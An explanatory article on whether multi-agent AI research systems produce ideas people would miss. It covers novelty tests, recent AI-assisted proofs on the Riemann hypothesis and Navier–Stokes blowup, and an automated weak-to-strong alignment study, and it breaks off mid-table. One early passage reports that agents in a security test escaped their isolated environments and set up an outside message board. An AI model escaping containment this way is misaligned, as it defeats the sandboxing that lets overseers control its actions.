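# Whether multi-agent AI systems generate research ideas that people would not find, and how people can oversee the results

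## Research agents and what would count as an idea people would not find

A research agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) connected to tools and run in a loop. The model reads a goal, takes a step such as searching the literature or running code, receives the result and picks the next step. This can continue for hours or weeks without human intervention. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses this autonomy to distinguish agents from research assistants, which only respond to requests. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on one problem and exchange findings, criticism or code. People call a very large one a swarm. These systems now propose hypotheses, run experiments, and write proofs and papers. This raises the questions of whether they reach ideas that unaided researchers would have missed, and how anyone can check work that arrives faster than people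 can read it.

Attempts to automate research are older than language models. Adam, a robot scientist of the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in laboratory experiments and analysed the results. But as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, people had engineered Adam's model of the organism and its search space in advance. In 2024, Sakana AI's The AI Scientist used language models for the whole research cycle, from the idea to the written paper and its review, but a person still had to write a template for each experiment.

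### How agents work together, and on what

Builders combine agents in roughly four ways, and many systems mix them. In one, a central agent divides the job, starts subagents and collects their reports. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude coordinated about sixty subagents this way while working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Other systems give each agent a fixed role. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which separate agents plan, search the literature, analyse data and check whether a finding is already known. All the agents use a running summary of the project, because important findings are hard to pick out of a full log that includes failed attempts and digressions. In one mode, the system pauses for a researcher's input when findings conflict or there is more than one way to proceed, and in the other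 it runs without human input, with a default limit of twenty cycles.

On a shared forum, agents post what they have and read what others posted, so no one has to assign the work. The best-known example arose by accident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environments and turned an outside service into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents there.

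Agents can also work independently and leave their results in a common archive. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) comes close to this. Its archive carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next over fifteen rounds of work on one problem.

The kind of task matters at least as much as how the agents are arranged. On a scored task, a program can measure success, for example by timing a new algorithm or passing a proof to a proof assistant, which checks every step. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions this way, but a person had to formulate the problem and supply the scorer. An open-ended task has no agreed automatic measure, so someone must judge what the result is worth. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms little more than a topic, some papers and an instruction to keep making progress. The swarms produced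 material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes, which Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate would take one person more than seven months to check.

A single research project often includes both scored and open-ended tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and counts only computer-checked proofs as successes. At 300 dollars an attempt, the best system succeeded about 3% of the time, and 63 of the problems are still open. Proving a given statement is a scored task, but deciding which statement is worth proving is open-ended and, in much of mathematics, harder. A high score on problems that people chose is therefore weak evidence that agents can find such problems themselves.

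### A claim about what would have happened otherwise

The claim that people would not have found an idea is counterfactual. It depends on what the same researchers would have done without agents, which nobody can observe. The claim also has three versions of different strength, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose agents discover that adding a textile dye to a battery's electrolyte doubles the battery's life. Perhaps a laboratory already planned to test the same dye the following month. Then people *had not found it yet*, and the agents saved a few weeks. Or perhaps battery groups never test dyes, but the number of researchers who work in both fields is slowly growing, and someone would have tried it around 2040. Then people *would have found it later*, and the agents saved more than a decade. A reader could not tell from the announcement which of these is true. The claim that people *could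 not have found it* would require a much stranger case, in which the effect appears only when someone changes forty ingredients at once in exact proportions, and every smaller change makes the battery worse, so no encouraging results would lead researchers to it.

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows how hard the sorting is. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so the number should stay below *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model (a single model, not a group of agents) disproved this by constructing ever larger sets with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for one fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians then simplified the proof and added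 their reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, or to look for a counterexample at all. So people could have found it, but quite possibly would not have for a long time. Evidence can bear on whether people would not find an idea in this sense, but none of the available tests can establish the far stronger claim that they could not find it.

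### Five indirect tests

The most common evidence is experts' ratings of how novel an idea is. These ratings depend on what the raters have come across before, not on whether other people would soon have found the idea, so the dye would score just as well if the rival laboratory were only a month behind. Ratings are also expensive and imprecise. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, had ten people with postgraduate degrees score research ideas from four sources. Ideas that a model had written up from three randomly drawn concepts averaged 3.75 for overall quality. The two best sources averaged 4.03, and the ideas for which Google's Gemini had chosen the concepts averaged 3.68. With ten ideas per source, differences this small are weak evidence that one source is better than another. Novelty alone is also easy to achieve. According to the survey *Large Language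 Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), an arbitrary combination is novel but lacks the value that a creative idea also needs.

An idea is stronger evidence if experts expected the approach to fail, because that explains why they did not try it. Erdős said for decades that he believed the unit distance conjecture, so that expectation was on record beforehand. Timothy Gowers writes in the collection by Alon and colleagues that he had thought about the problem a little but that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. There was also a technical reason for pessimism. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and the natural generalisation replaces these with another number system of the same type. Will Sawin shows that any one fixed system gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice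 of system matters. The model's construction instead uses an infinite sequence of larger and larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample himself, had considered doing this but found it too daunting.

The weakness is that experts can hold an expectation firmly even when a few hints would overturn it. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to reconstruct the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, since an expert without hints could in principle try all 2^*k* possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is about one bit, though it counts for more here because so few people thought the conjecture was false. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints for this proof would be fairly short. If so, the experts were close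 to the proof by this measure, even though few of them expected a counterexample.

An AI solution to a long-open problem is strong evidence of an idea people would not find only if people have tried hard to solve the problem. Many problems stay open because nobody tries them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, makes this distinction: "Problem obscurity is not difficulty". When researchers had an AI system screen 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open, graders checked 200 of its candidate solutions and found 63 correct. They counted 13 as meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

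Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, but Thomas Bloom points out that most of them were probably trying to prove the conjecture. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try in earnest to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth the effort, and know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to complete the argument. Very little of the eighty years of work on the problem may have met all these conditions.

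Searching for an earlier source has a more ordinary limitation, which is that failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. AI systems produced a proof for Erdős problem 397, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. For problem 728, a forum participant with a strong record of finding old solutions looked for one and found nothing, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that one may still exist. Solutions to Erdős's problems are scattered across decades of publications, so according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it can be very hard to tell an open problem from one that was solved long ago and mostly forgotten. Paywalls make this harder. Gusev and Bernal Neira rightly conclude that calling a result "new"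 only means that the searcher found no earlier source in the material they could access.

Another test is whether a person independently reaches the same result soon afterwards. If someone does, the most that can be claimed is that people had not found it yet. If nobody does, that shows very little, because once a result is public, everyone has the hints and nobody gets credit for finding it again. A second AI system can repeat the attempt offline. *Stellar Colosseum* did this for the unit distance problem and arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's argument, but this is evidence about what AI systems can find, not about what people can find. It is also becoming hard to find people who work without AI. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes a set of 110 recently solved problems, mostly in mathematics. The solvers credit an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of them, disclose some AI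 assistance for another 36, and disclose none for the remaining 19.

Of the five, the best evidence available seems to be a record that people expected the idea to fail, together with real effort by people in the right direction. A high novelty rating and a literature search that finds no match are closer to minimum requirements.

### The objection that models only recombine

All this testing would be unnecessary if a language model could not have a new idea in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

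1. A language model learns by predicting text that people have already written.
2. Whatever it produces is therefore a recombination of that text.
3. A recombination of existing material is not a new idea.
4. So no language model, alone or in a group, can produce a new idea.

The premise about training is roughly right for a model but incomplete for an agent, because an agent that runs a simulation or an experiment receives information that no existing text contains. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), the most formal recent version of the argument, places a task beyond a model's reach if the task requires extrapolation outside the region that the training data span, a causal structure absent from those data, or information from after the training date. Its evidence is that models asked to generate scientific data produced output that broke physical laws. This is a strong reason not to let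 models invent measurements, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that can take measurements.

Whether everything a model produces is recombination depends on how broadly the word is defined. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished combining familiar concepts, exploring a given space of concepts, and transforming the space itself. The objection that models only recombine is strongest against claims of transformation. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, uses the historian Thomas Kuhn's terms to argue that training makes a model favour the prevailing paradigm, which groundbreaking ideas challenge. The unit distance case is some evidence against this, because the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone accepted. But a mistaken conjecture is not a paradigm, and Bloom notes that the counterexample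 introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

The weakest premise is that recombining existing ideas cannot produce a new one. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that much human research consists of applying a known technique to a new problem or joining ideas from two fields. They cite an analysis of almost 18 million papers, in which the most cited work combined largely conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier sources. If the premise were true, most of that work would not count as new either. It makes more sense to treat novelty as a property of the result. The unit distance theorem was not in the literature, although the main ingredients of its proof were, and anyone can confirm this without settling what happens inside the model.

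Even if models can propose unfamiliar ideas, they may rarely do so. Artiles and colleagues broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring concepts and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 novel combinations of three concepts, one request at a time. By a standard measure of diversity, the 300 combinations amounted to about 57 distinct ideas. The figure rose to 198 when the model produced all 300 in one go and could see its own list, so the repetition seems to be more a default tendency than a limit on what the model can produce.

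Their own method got 225. It ranks each combination by

*F* = (1 − β)·*C* + β·*U*,

where *C* scores how well the concepts fit together in one paper, *U* scores how far the combination lies from the past work of any group of authors, and β sets the weight on distance. This is the nearest thing there is to a working definition of an idea people are unlikely to propose. To test it they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, took the 10,000 best of about 1.14 million combinations, and counted how many turned up in 2025 papers. With no weight on distance, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that researchers went on to publish, about 36 times what chance would give. At β = 0.4 it contained fewer in total, 453, but more that had never appeared together before (40, up from 29). At β = 0.9 it contained none.

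That last figure is ambiguous because the test counts an idea as a success only if people published it within a year. The most remote combinations may be worthless, or they may be the ideas that people would not find, and the test counts both as failures.

### Can a program judge novelty?

Because expert judgment is slow, most research systems use a model to compare each idea with earlier work and discard those that look familiar. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven such checks. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals, which a good check should reject. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should keep, each with a contribution that was absent from earlier papers and that researchers later published.

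| Novelty check | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Later-published ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Si et al. | 380 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov (Liu and colleagues) | 367 | 1.5% |

The check from Si et al. caught every disguised paper because it rejected nearly everything. It still rejected 359 of the 380 proposals after the experimenters had removed the original paper from the comparison set. A system with such a filter discards good ideas before any person sees them, so its final output understates what its agents came up with. ClaimNov does better by splitting a proposal into claims and comparing each with claims from earlier papers, so that one familiar part does not get the whole proposal rejected. CoI-Agent's existing check did not differ significantly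 from ClaimNov in performance. Both checks compared each disguised paper with at most twenty papers, including the original. Finding the original in the whole literature is harder. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a benchmark on which models found under a tenth of the difficult targets.

The verdicts are also unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) showed six models pairs of ideas and asked which was more novel. In the main comparison, one idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper that reviewers had praised for its originality, and the other came from a simple AI generator. Deleting a single sentence about reviewers from the instructions changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs and cut its accuracy by 53 percentage points. Measuring accuracy required assuming that the generated ideas were less novel, but even if that assumption is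 wrong, two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

Giving the judges related papers did little to improve their judgments and sometimes made them worse. One judge had rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the human reviewers did. After reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This is the same recombination objection, applied here to a human author's idea.

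Models also seem to overrate machine-written work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from real papers. The AI judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and preferred them, while experts in the field preferred the questions from the papers. Benchmarks built on human work, such as *NovBench* (2026), which covers published papers, cannot reveal this kind of bias.

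All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may judge better. But in the one attempt at a stronger judge, Sternlicht and colleagues gave unlimited literature searches to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any of their six models. It cost ten times as much as an older model that had received just five abstracts of related work per idea, and scored 11 points lower.

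## The case from mathematics that agents find what people miss

Famous open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties. A proof assistant can settle whether a proof is correct, and a problem's history shows how long people worked on it and which approaches they tried. The case that agents find what people miss rests mostly on three results from the second half of 2026, which concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis itself. People contributed very different amounts to each, so the results do not all support the same conclusion.

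### More zeros on the critical line

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs that make it zero, called its zeros, determine the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of the zeros, except for a well-understood family called the trivial zeros, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, the critical line. There are infinitely many nontrivial zeros, so checking them one by one can never prove the conjecture. Mathematicians have instead proved that some minimum share of them lies on the line, and by 2020 they had raised that minimum to 41.6%.

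In August 2026 Claude raised the bound to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about sixty subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's arguments. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they produced the new bound. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and left the mathematical choices to the model.

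The proof counts zeros on the critical line without locating them. It uses a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to every member of some space. For example, *x*² − *y*² assigns a number to every point in the plane and is positive along the x-axis and negative along the y-axis. Claude's form goes back to the mathematician André Weil and acts on a space of functions. Zeros on the critical line produce directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line produce directions in which it is negative. Information about how many directions are positive therefore helps determine how many zeros lie on the line.

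Mathematicians can also compute certain totals for the same form from the prime numbers, without knowing where any zero is. These amount to the sum of the form's values along independent directions and the sum of the squares of those values. An inequality then uses the totals to give a minimum for the count. In its simplest version, if a list of numbers has a positive sum *S* and the squares add up to *Q*, at least *S*²/*Q* of the numbers must be positive. For example, if the sum is 10 and the squares add up to 12.5, at least 8 of the numbers must be positive. Claude (2026), the paper on the result, which names the model as its author, also uses Sylvester's law of inertia. This law guarantees that the number of positive directions stays the same however one writes the form, so a count made from the primes also holds for the form written in terms of the zeros.

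Most of the ideas had already been published. Hugh Montgomery introduced the relevant techniques in 1973, but they depended on the Riemann hypothesis being true, so they could not be used to prove anything about how many zeros obey it. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh recently removed that assumption in a series of papers. Claude combined their work with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. According to Anthropic, specialists would not find the calculation with primes surprising. The new step was to treat the whole space at once, positive and negative directions together, and to allow cross terms in the form instead of first arranging for them to vanish. Anthropic attributes this step to "courage" more than to any new technique.

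This is good evidence that people had missed something. They had been raising the proven share for decades, and the jump of more than 25 percentage points came from joining two bodies of published work. Dan Goldston, one of the two outside experts who examined Claude's paper, co-authored the series it builds on, so at least one expert had already contributed to half of the combination. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* suggests that nobody got there first because most serious mathematicians would consider any attempt on the hypothesis a waste of time. That explains why few people attack the hypothesis itself better than it explains why those who worked on the proven share did not try this.

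It is much weaker evidence that people would have kept missing it. The papers that removed Montgomery's assumption are recent, so people had little time to combine them with Bombieri's. Gusev and Bernal Neira also report that a later, independent proof reached the same bounds by a different method. Whoever wrote that proof may have known which bounds to aim for, which would have helped a lot. But the second proof still makes it less likely that the result depended on an idea that only Claude would have had.

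The session records show in unusual detail where the idea came from. Claude, as coordinator, did almost no mathematics itself. It launched subagents with written briefs, and each subagent saw only its brief and the files it was assigned to read there. According to Anthropic, each brief named a target, usually gave the coordinator's forecast of the outcome, and required a control case, which is a function or number system that resembles the real one but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for the control must contain a mistake, so the subagents could discard bad ideas with little work.

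One subagent, labelled E2, was asked to develop an idea for limiting the number of zeros *off* the line. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces three and a half hours of its work. E2 found that the suggested approach yielded nothing. It then reached a key intermediate result by using the same mathematical object in a way the brief had not suggested, so the step came from neither a person nor the coordinator's plan. By Anthropic's count, two of the sixty subagents developed the key ideas, 13 fed them suggestions, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first draft of the paper.

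### Blowup in a fluid under an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes over time:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *p* is the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* an outside force on the fluid. The condition on the right means that the fluid does not compress. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. A flow that does not stay smooth develops a singularity, or blowup, in which some quantity such as the speed becomes infinite after a finite time and the equations stop describing the flow.

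On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can occur in three dimensions if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A swarm of about ten thousand agents, all running an internal model, produced the solution. According to OpenAI's account, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, they reached it 88 hours after launch. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI's staff chose the problems and launched the agents.

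The force is an essential part of the result. Some official versions of the problem include it, and the Clay Institute said three days after the announcement that the problem "has apparently been settled". But most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without a force (*f* = 0), which OpenAI's proof does not cover. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

People had already recognised that the force could help produce a blowup. Most experts leave *f* out of the equations because they assume that any blowup would happen with or without it. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that this neglected term might be enough by itself to cause one. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains their strategy, which builds a flow in stages. Each stage adds a small, localised and rapidly varying correction to the flow from the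 stage before. The slower parts of the flow amplify this correction exponentially, so that it becomes dominant just in time for the next stage, but the correction hardly affects them. The force makes up for whatever the equations leave unbalanced. The main difficulty is keeping this force smooth, because a blowup is much less interesting if the force is itself rough. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make it fairly regular, but not smooth.

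The main idea behind OpenAI's own proof is harder to identify. The company published a 166-page written version, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. If they are right, the written version may not describe the argument that the computer checked, and a reader who wants to know how original the idea was would have to extract it from the Lean code.

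### The dispute over where the Navier–Stokes ideas came from

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already close. They had spent about a year extending the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as a personal collaboration, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In mid-August they obtained blowup with a smooth force for two related systems, the Boussinesq equations and the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity). They posted these results, with Lean proofs, the day before OpenAI's announcement. They also reported having a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but did not release it because they had not finished verifying it.

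Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, which inspired it to try its new model on all the open ones. It also says its own investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe both accounts and say they cannot settle who did what. The episode added to a wider argument about AI companies and mathematics, in which more than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration against treating famous problems as benchmarks.

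The dispute matters for originality even if nobody at OpenAI saw any of Buckmaster's work. By Gowers's measure, which counts the hints an expert would need, learning that a famous problem has been solved is a valuable hint, because it means that spending millions of dollars on such problems may be worthwhile. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own account. But a rumour about two unspecified problems would not reveal how to build a singularity, and OpenAI's decision to try every open Millennium problem is consistent with the company not knowing which ones to pursue.

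Either way, the result is weak evidence that people would not have found the idea. It is mainly evidence that agents speed up research. The idea of exploiting the force came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already extended it to smooth forces in closely related equations, and would quite plausibly have reached the full result within months. But they also used AI heavily, so their progress is weak evidence of what mathematicians would have done without agents. Buckmaster stressed that such work now takes one mathematician with a language model only about a month.

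A later result supports the same conclusion. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, the version of the problem that most people had in mind. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. They again relied heavily on AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows "one of the expected paths". It uses numerical computation to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had known that this approach might work but had lacked a way to carry it out.

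### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

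The idea comes from a version of the Riemann hypothesis that has already been proved, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace the whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, and a zero that repeats *m* times counts *m* times. So building a polynomial that vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points proves that *N* is at most *d*/*m*, which is a tight bound when *m* is large. But finding repeated zeros normally involves derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

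*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". He singles out the step that replaces multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves the same purpose as one more repetition of a zero. For a weighted sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, so the primes up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

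Other mathematicians cannot yet say much about how original the proof is. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, described an argument that draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Until someone extracts a readable argument, the main testimony about its originality comes from Alpöge, who helped to make it and works for the company that built Claude.

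Even so, no other result has such a strong record of human effort behind it. People had worked on the problem for 167 years. Nearly all of them believed the hypothesis, so they were trying to prove the right thing, unlike the mathematicians who worked on the unit distance conjecture. Hardly anyone expected a proof soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus still pointed to 2035. These predictions were about the date, though, so they don't show that anyone had dismissed the approach that works.

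The breadth of the argument is probably a better reason to think that people would have missed it. Hardly any mathematician knows fifty years of number theory well, and specialists who collectively do would have needed a reason to work together on this particular plan. A model that has learned all of these fields doesn't face that problem. This advantage is different from having a strange idea, and it would apply to any problem whose solution draws on many specialities.

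It is unclear how much of this should count as a discovery by agents. Reports present the proof as the work of one mathematician and Claude, without a swarm like OpenAI's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge steered the work for months. Nobody has tested this directly, but two attempts roughly approximate a test. In August, Claude and its subagents worked on the hypothesis without mathematical guidance and got only the bound on zeros. In September, OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium problems, including this one, and did not solve it. Alpöge and Claude together then succeeded within weeks.

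That comparison favours Marcus, but not decisively, because other things changed between September and November. The timeline in Alpöge's statement begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced, a "Stepanov determinant", and ends with the proof on 16 November. Models had also improved. An unguided attempt in November that could use the determinant might have gone better than the one in August.

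There may also be a human proof. A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that it was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo at Stanford, had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. Masullo had worked on the proof for about twelve years and had planned to polish it for another year before announcing it. If it is sound, people would have had the theorem by about the end of 2027 without any AI, so the most anyone could claim for Alpöge and Claude's work is that people had not yet found the theorem.

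The draft does not currently support that much. Within about eight hours, several readers used AI models to find problems in it. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists a key calculation that may be wrong and another inference that fails. It adds that the part meant to deliver the final conclusion was still a placeholder, without the statement or proof of the central theorem. Masullo says the mathematics is complete and only the writing remains, but he also says he knew the draft contained many errors. Conrad says it is undergoing major revision. If a corrected version appears, it will be hard to know how much the existence of a proven theorem and the help of AI readers contributed to it.

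### How often the search fails

All three results are successes that someone chose to announce. They show that AI systems can find things people have missed, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The same projects also had many failures. Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis came to nothing, as did the work of half its subagents in the second attempt. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted in September. More than half of those tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and they yielded no second Millennium Prize solution.

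In October OpenAI released a large batch of further results. Torres counts 377 and says that most came from a single prompt, while Williams counts 706 significant ones. Either number is remarkable for open problems resolved with little human guidance, and makes the famous cases hard to dismiss as flukes. But to judge the success rate, we would also need to know how many problems the model attempted.

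Two older projects do report the outcome for every problem they tried. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. But no expert would have spent a few months on each of 67 problems in many different areas. Like Sumner, his team found that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, and they do not know why.

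The screening of 700 Erdős problems had a much lower yield. The system produced candidate solutions to 212 of them, and 137 of the 200 that graders checked were wrong. Thirteen were meaningful, but most of those were rediscoveries, so at most six could have been new, less than 1% of the 700. Current rates are probably higher, because the system was older than the models behind the results of late 2026. But the graders had to work through all 200 solutions to find the few that mattered, and they would still have to do this checking with a better model.

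## The case from machine-learning research, where agents beat a human baseline

The results in mathematics do not show how people would have done, because nobody gave mathematicians the same problem, hours and budget as the agents. Machine-learning research allows a more direct comparison, since many experiments take only minutes or hours and a program can score the outcome. Researchers can also attempt the same task under known conditions, including time and resources, and their results serve as a human baseline.

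In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which nine agents far outscored two of its researchers on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Later studies compared agents with more people on more tasks, and the agents usually won. It is less clear that they won with ideas that people would not have had.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People train current models partly by judging their answers, which will stop working if models produce answers too complex for people to judge. Nobody can test a solution on such models yet, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in. A small model plays the human supervisor and a larger one plays the superhuman model. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, describes three steps:

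1. Researchers train the small model on a task with correct answers, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train the larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, roughly the best the student could hope to reach.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

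PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has closed 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97. One that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would score 0, and one that did worse than its teacher would score below 0.

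*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task, picking the better of two replies to a user, was not an easy one. According to EleutherAI, Burns and colleagues had found that students outperformed their teachers on language tasks and chess, but not on reward modelling, which also involves predicting which reply people prefer.

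Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training the student on all the teacher's labels, training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about, drawing on what the student already knew without using labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Then nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, took over. They had separate workspaces, a shared forum, a common store of code and the researchers' implementations of the four methods. The correct test answers stayed on a remote server, which returned only a score. Anthropic gave each agent a short, deliberately vague starting direction, then let it propose ideas, run experiments and decide what to try next. After five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

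### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues describe five of the ideas.

| Idea | Main step | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Finds a direction inside the student that seems to separate right from wrong answers, then makes random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers confident and independent of the order of the replies | 0.93 |
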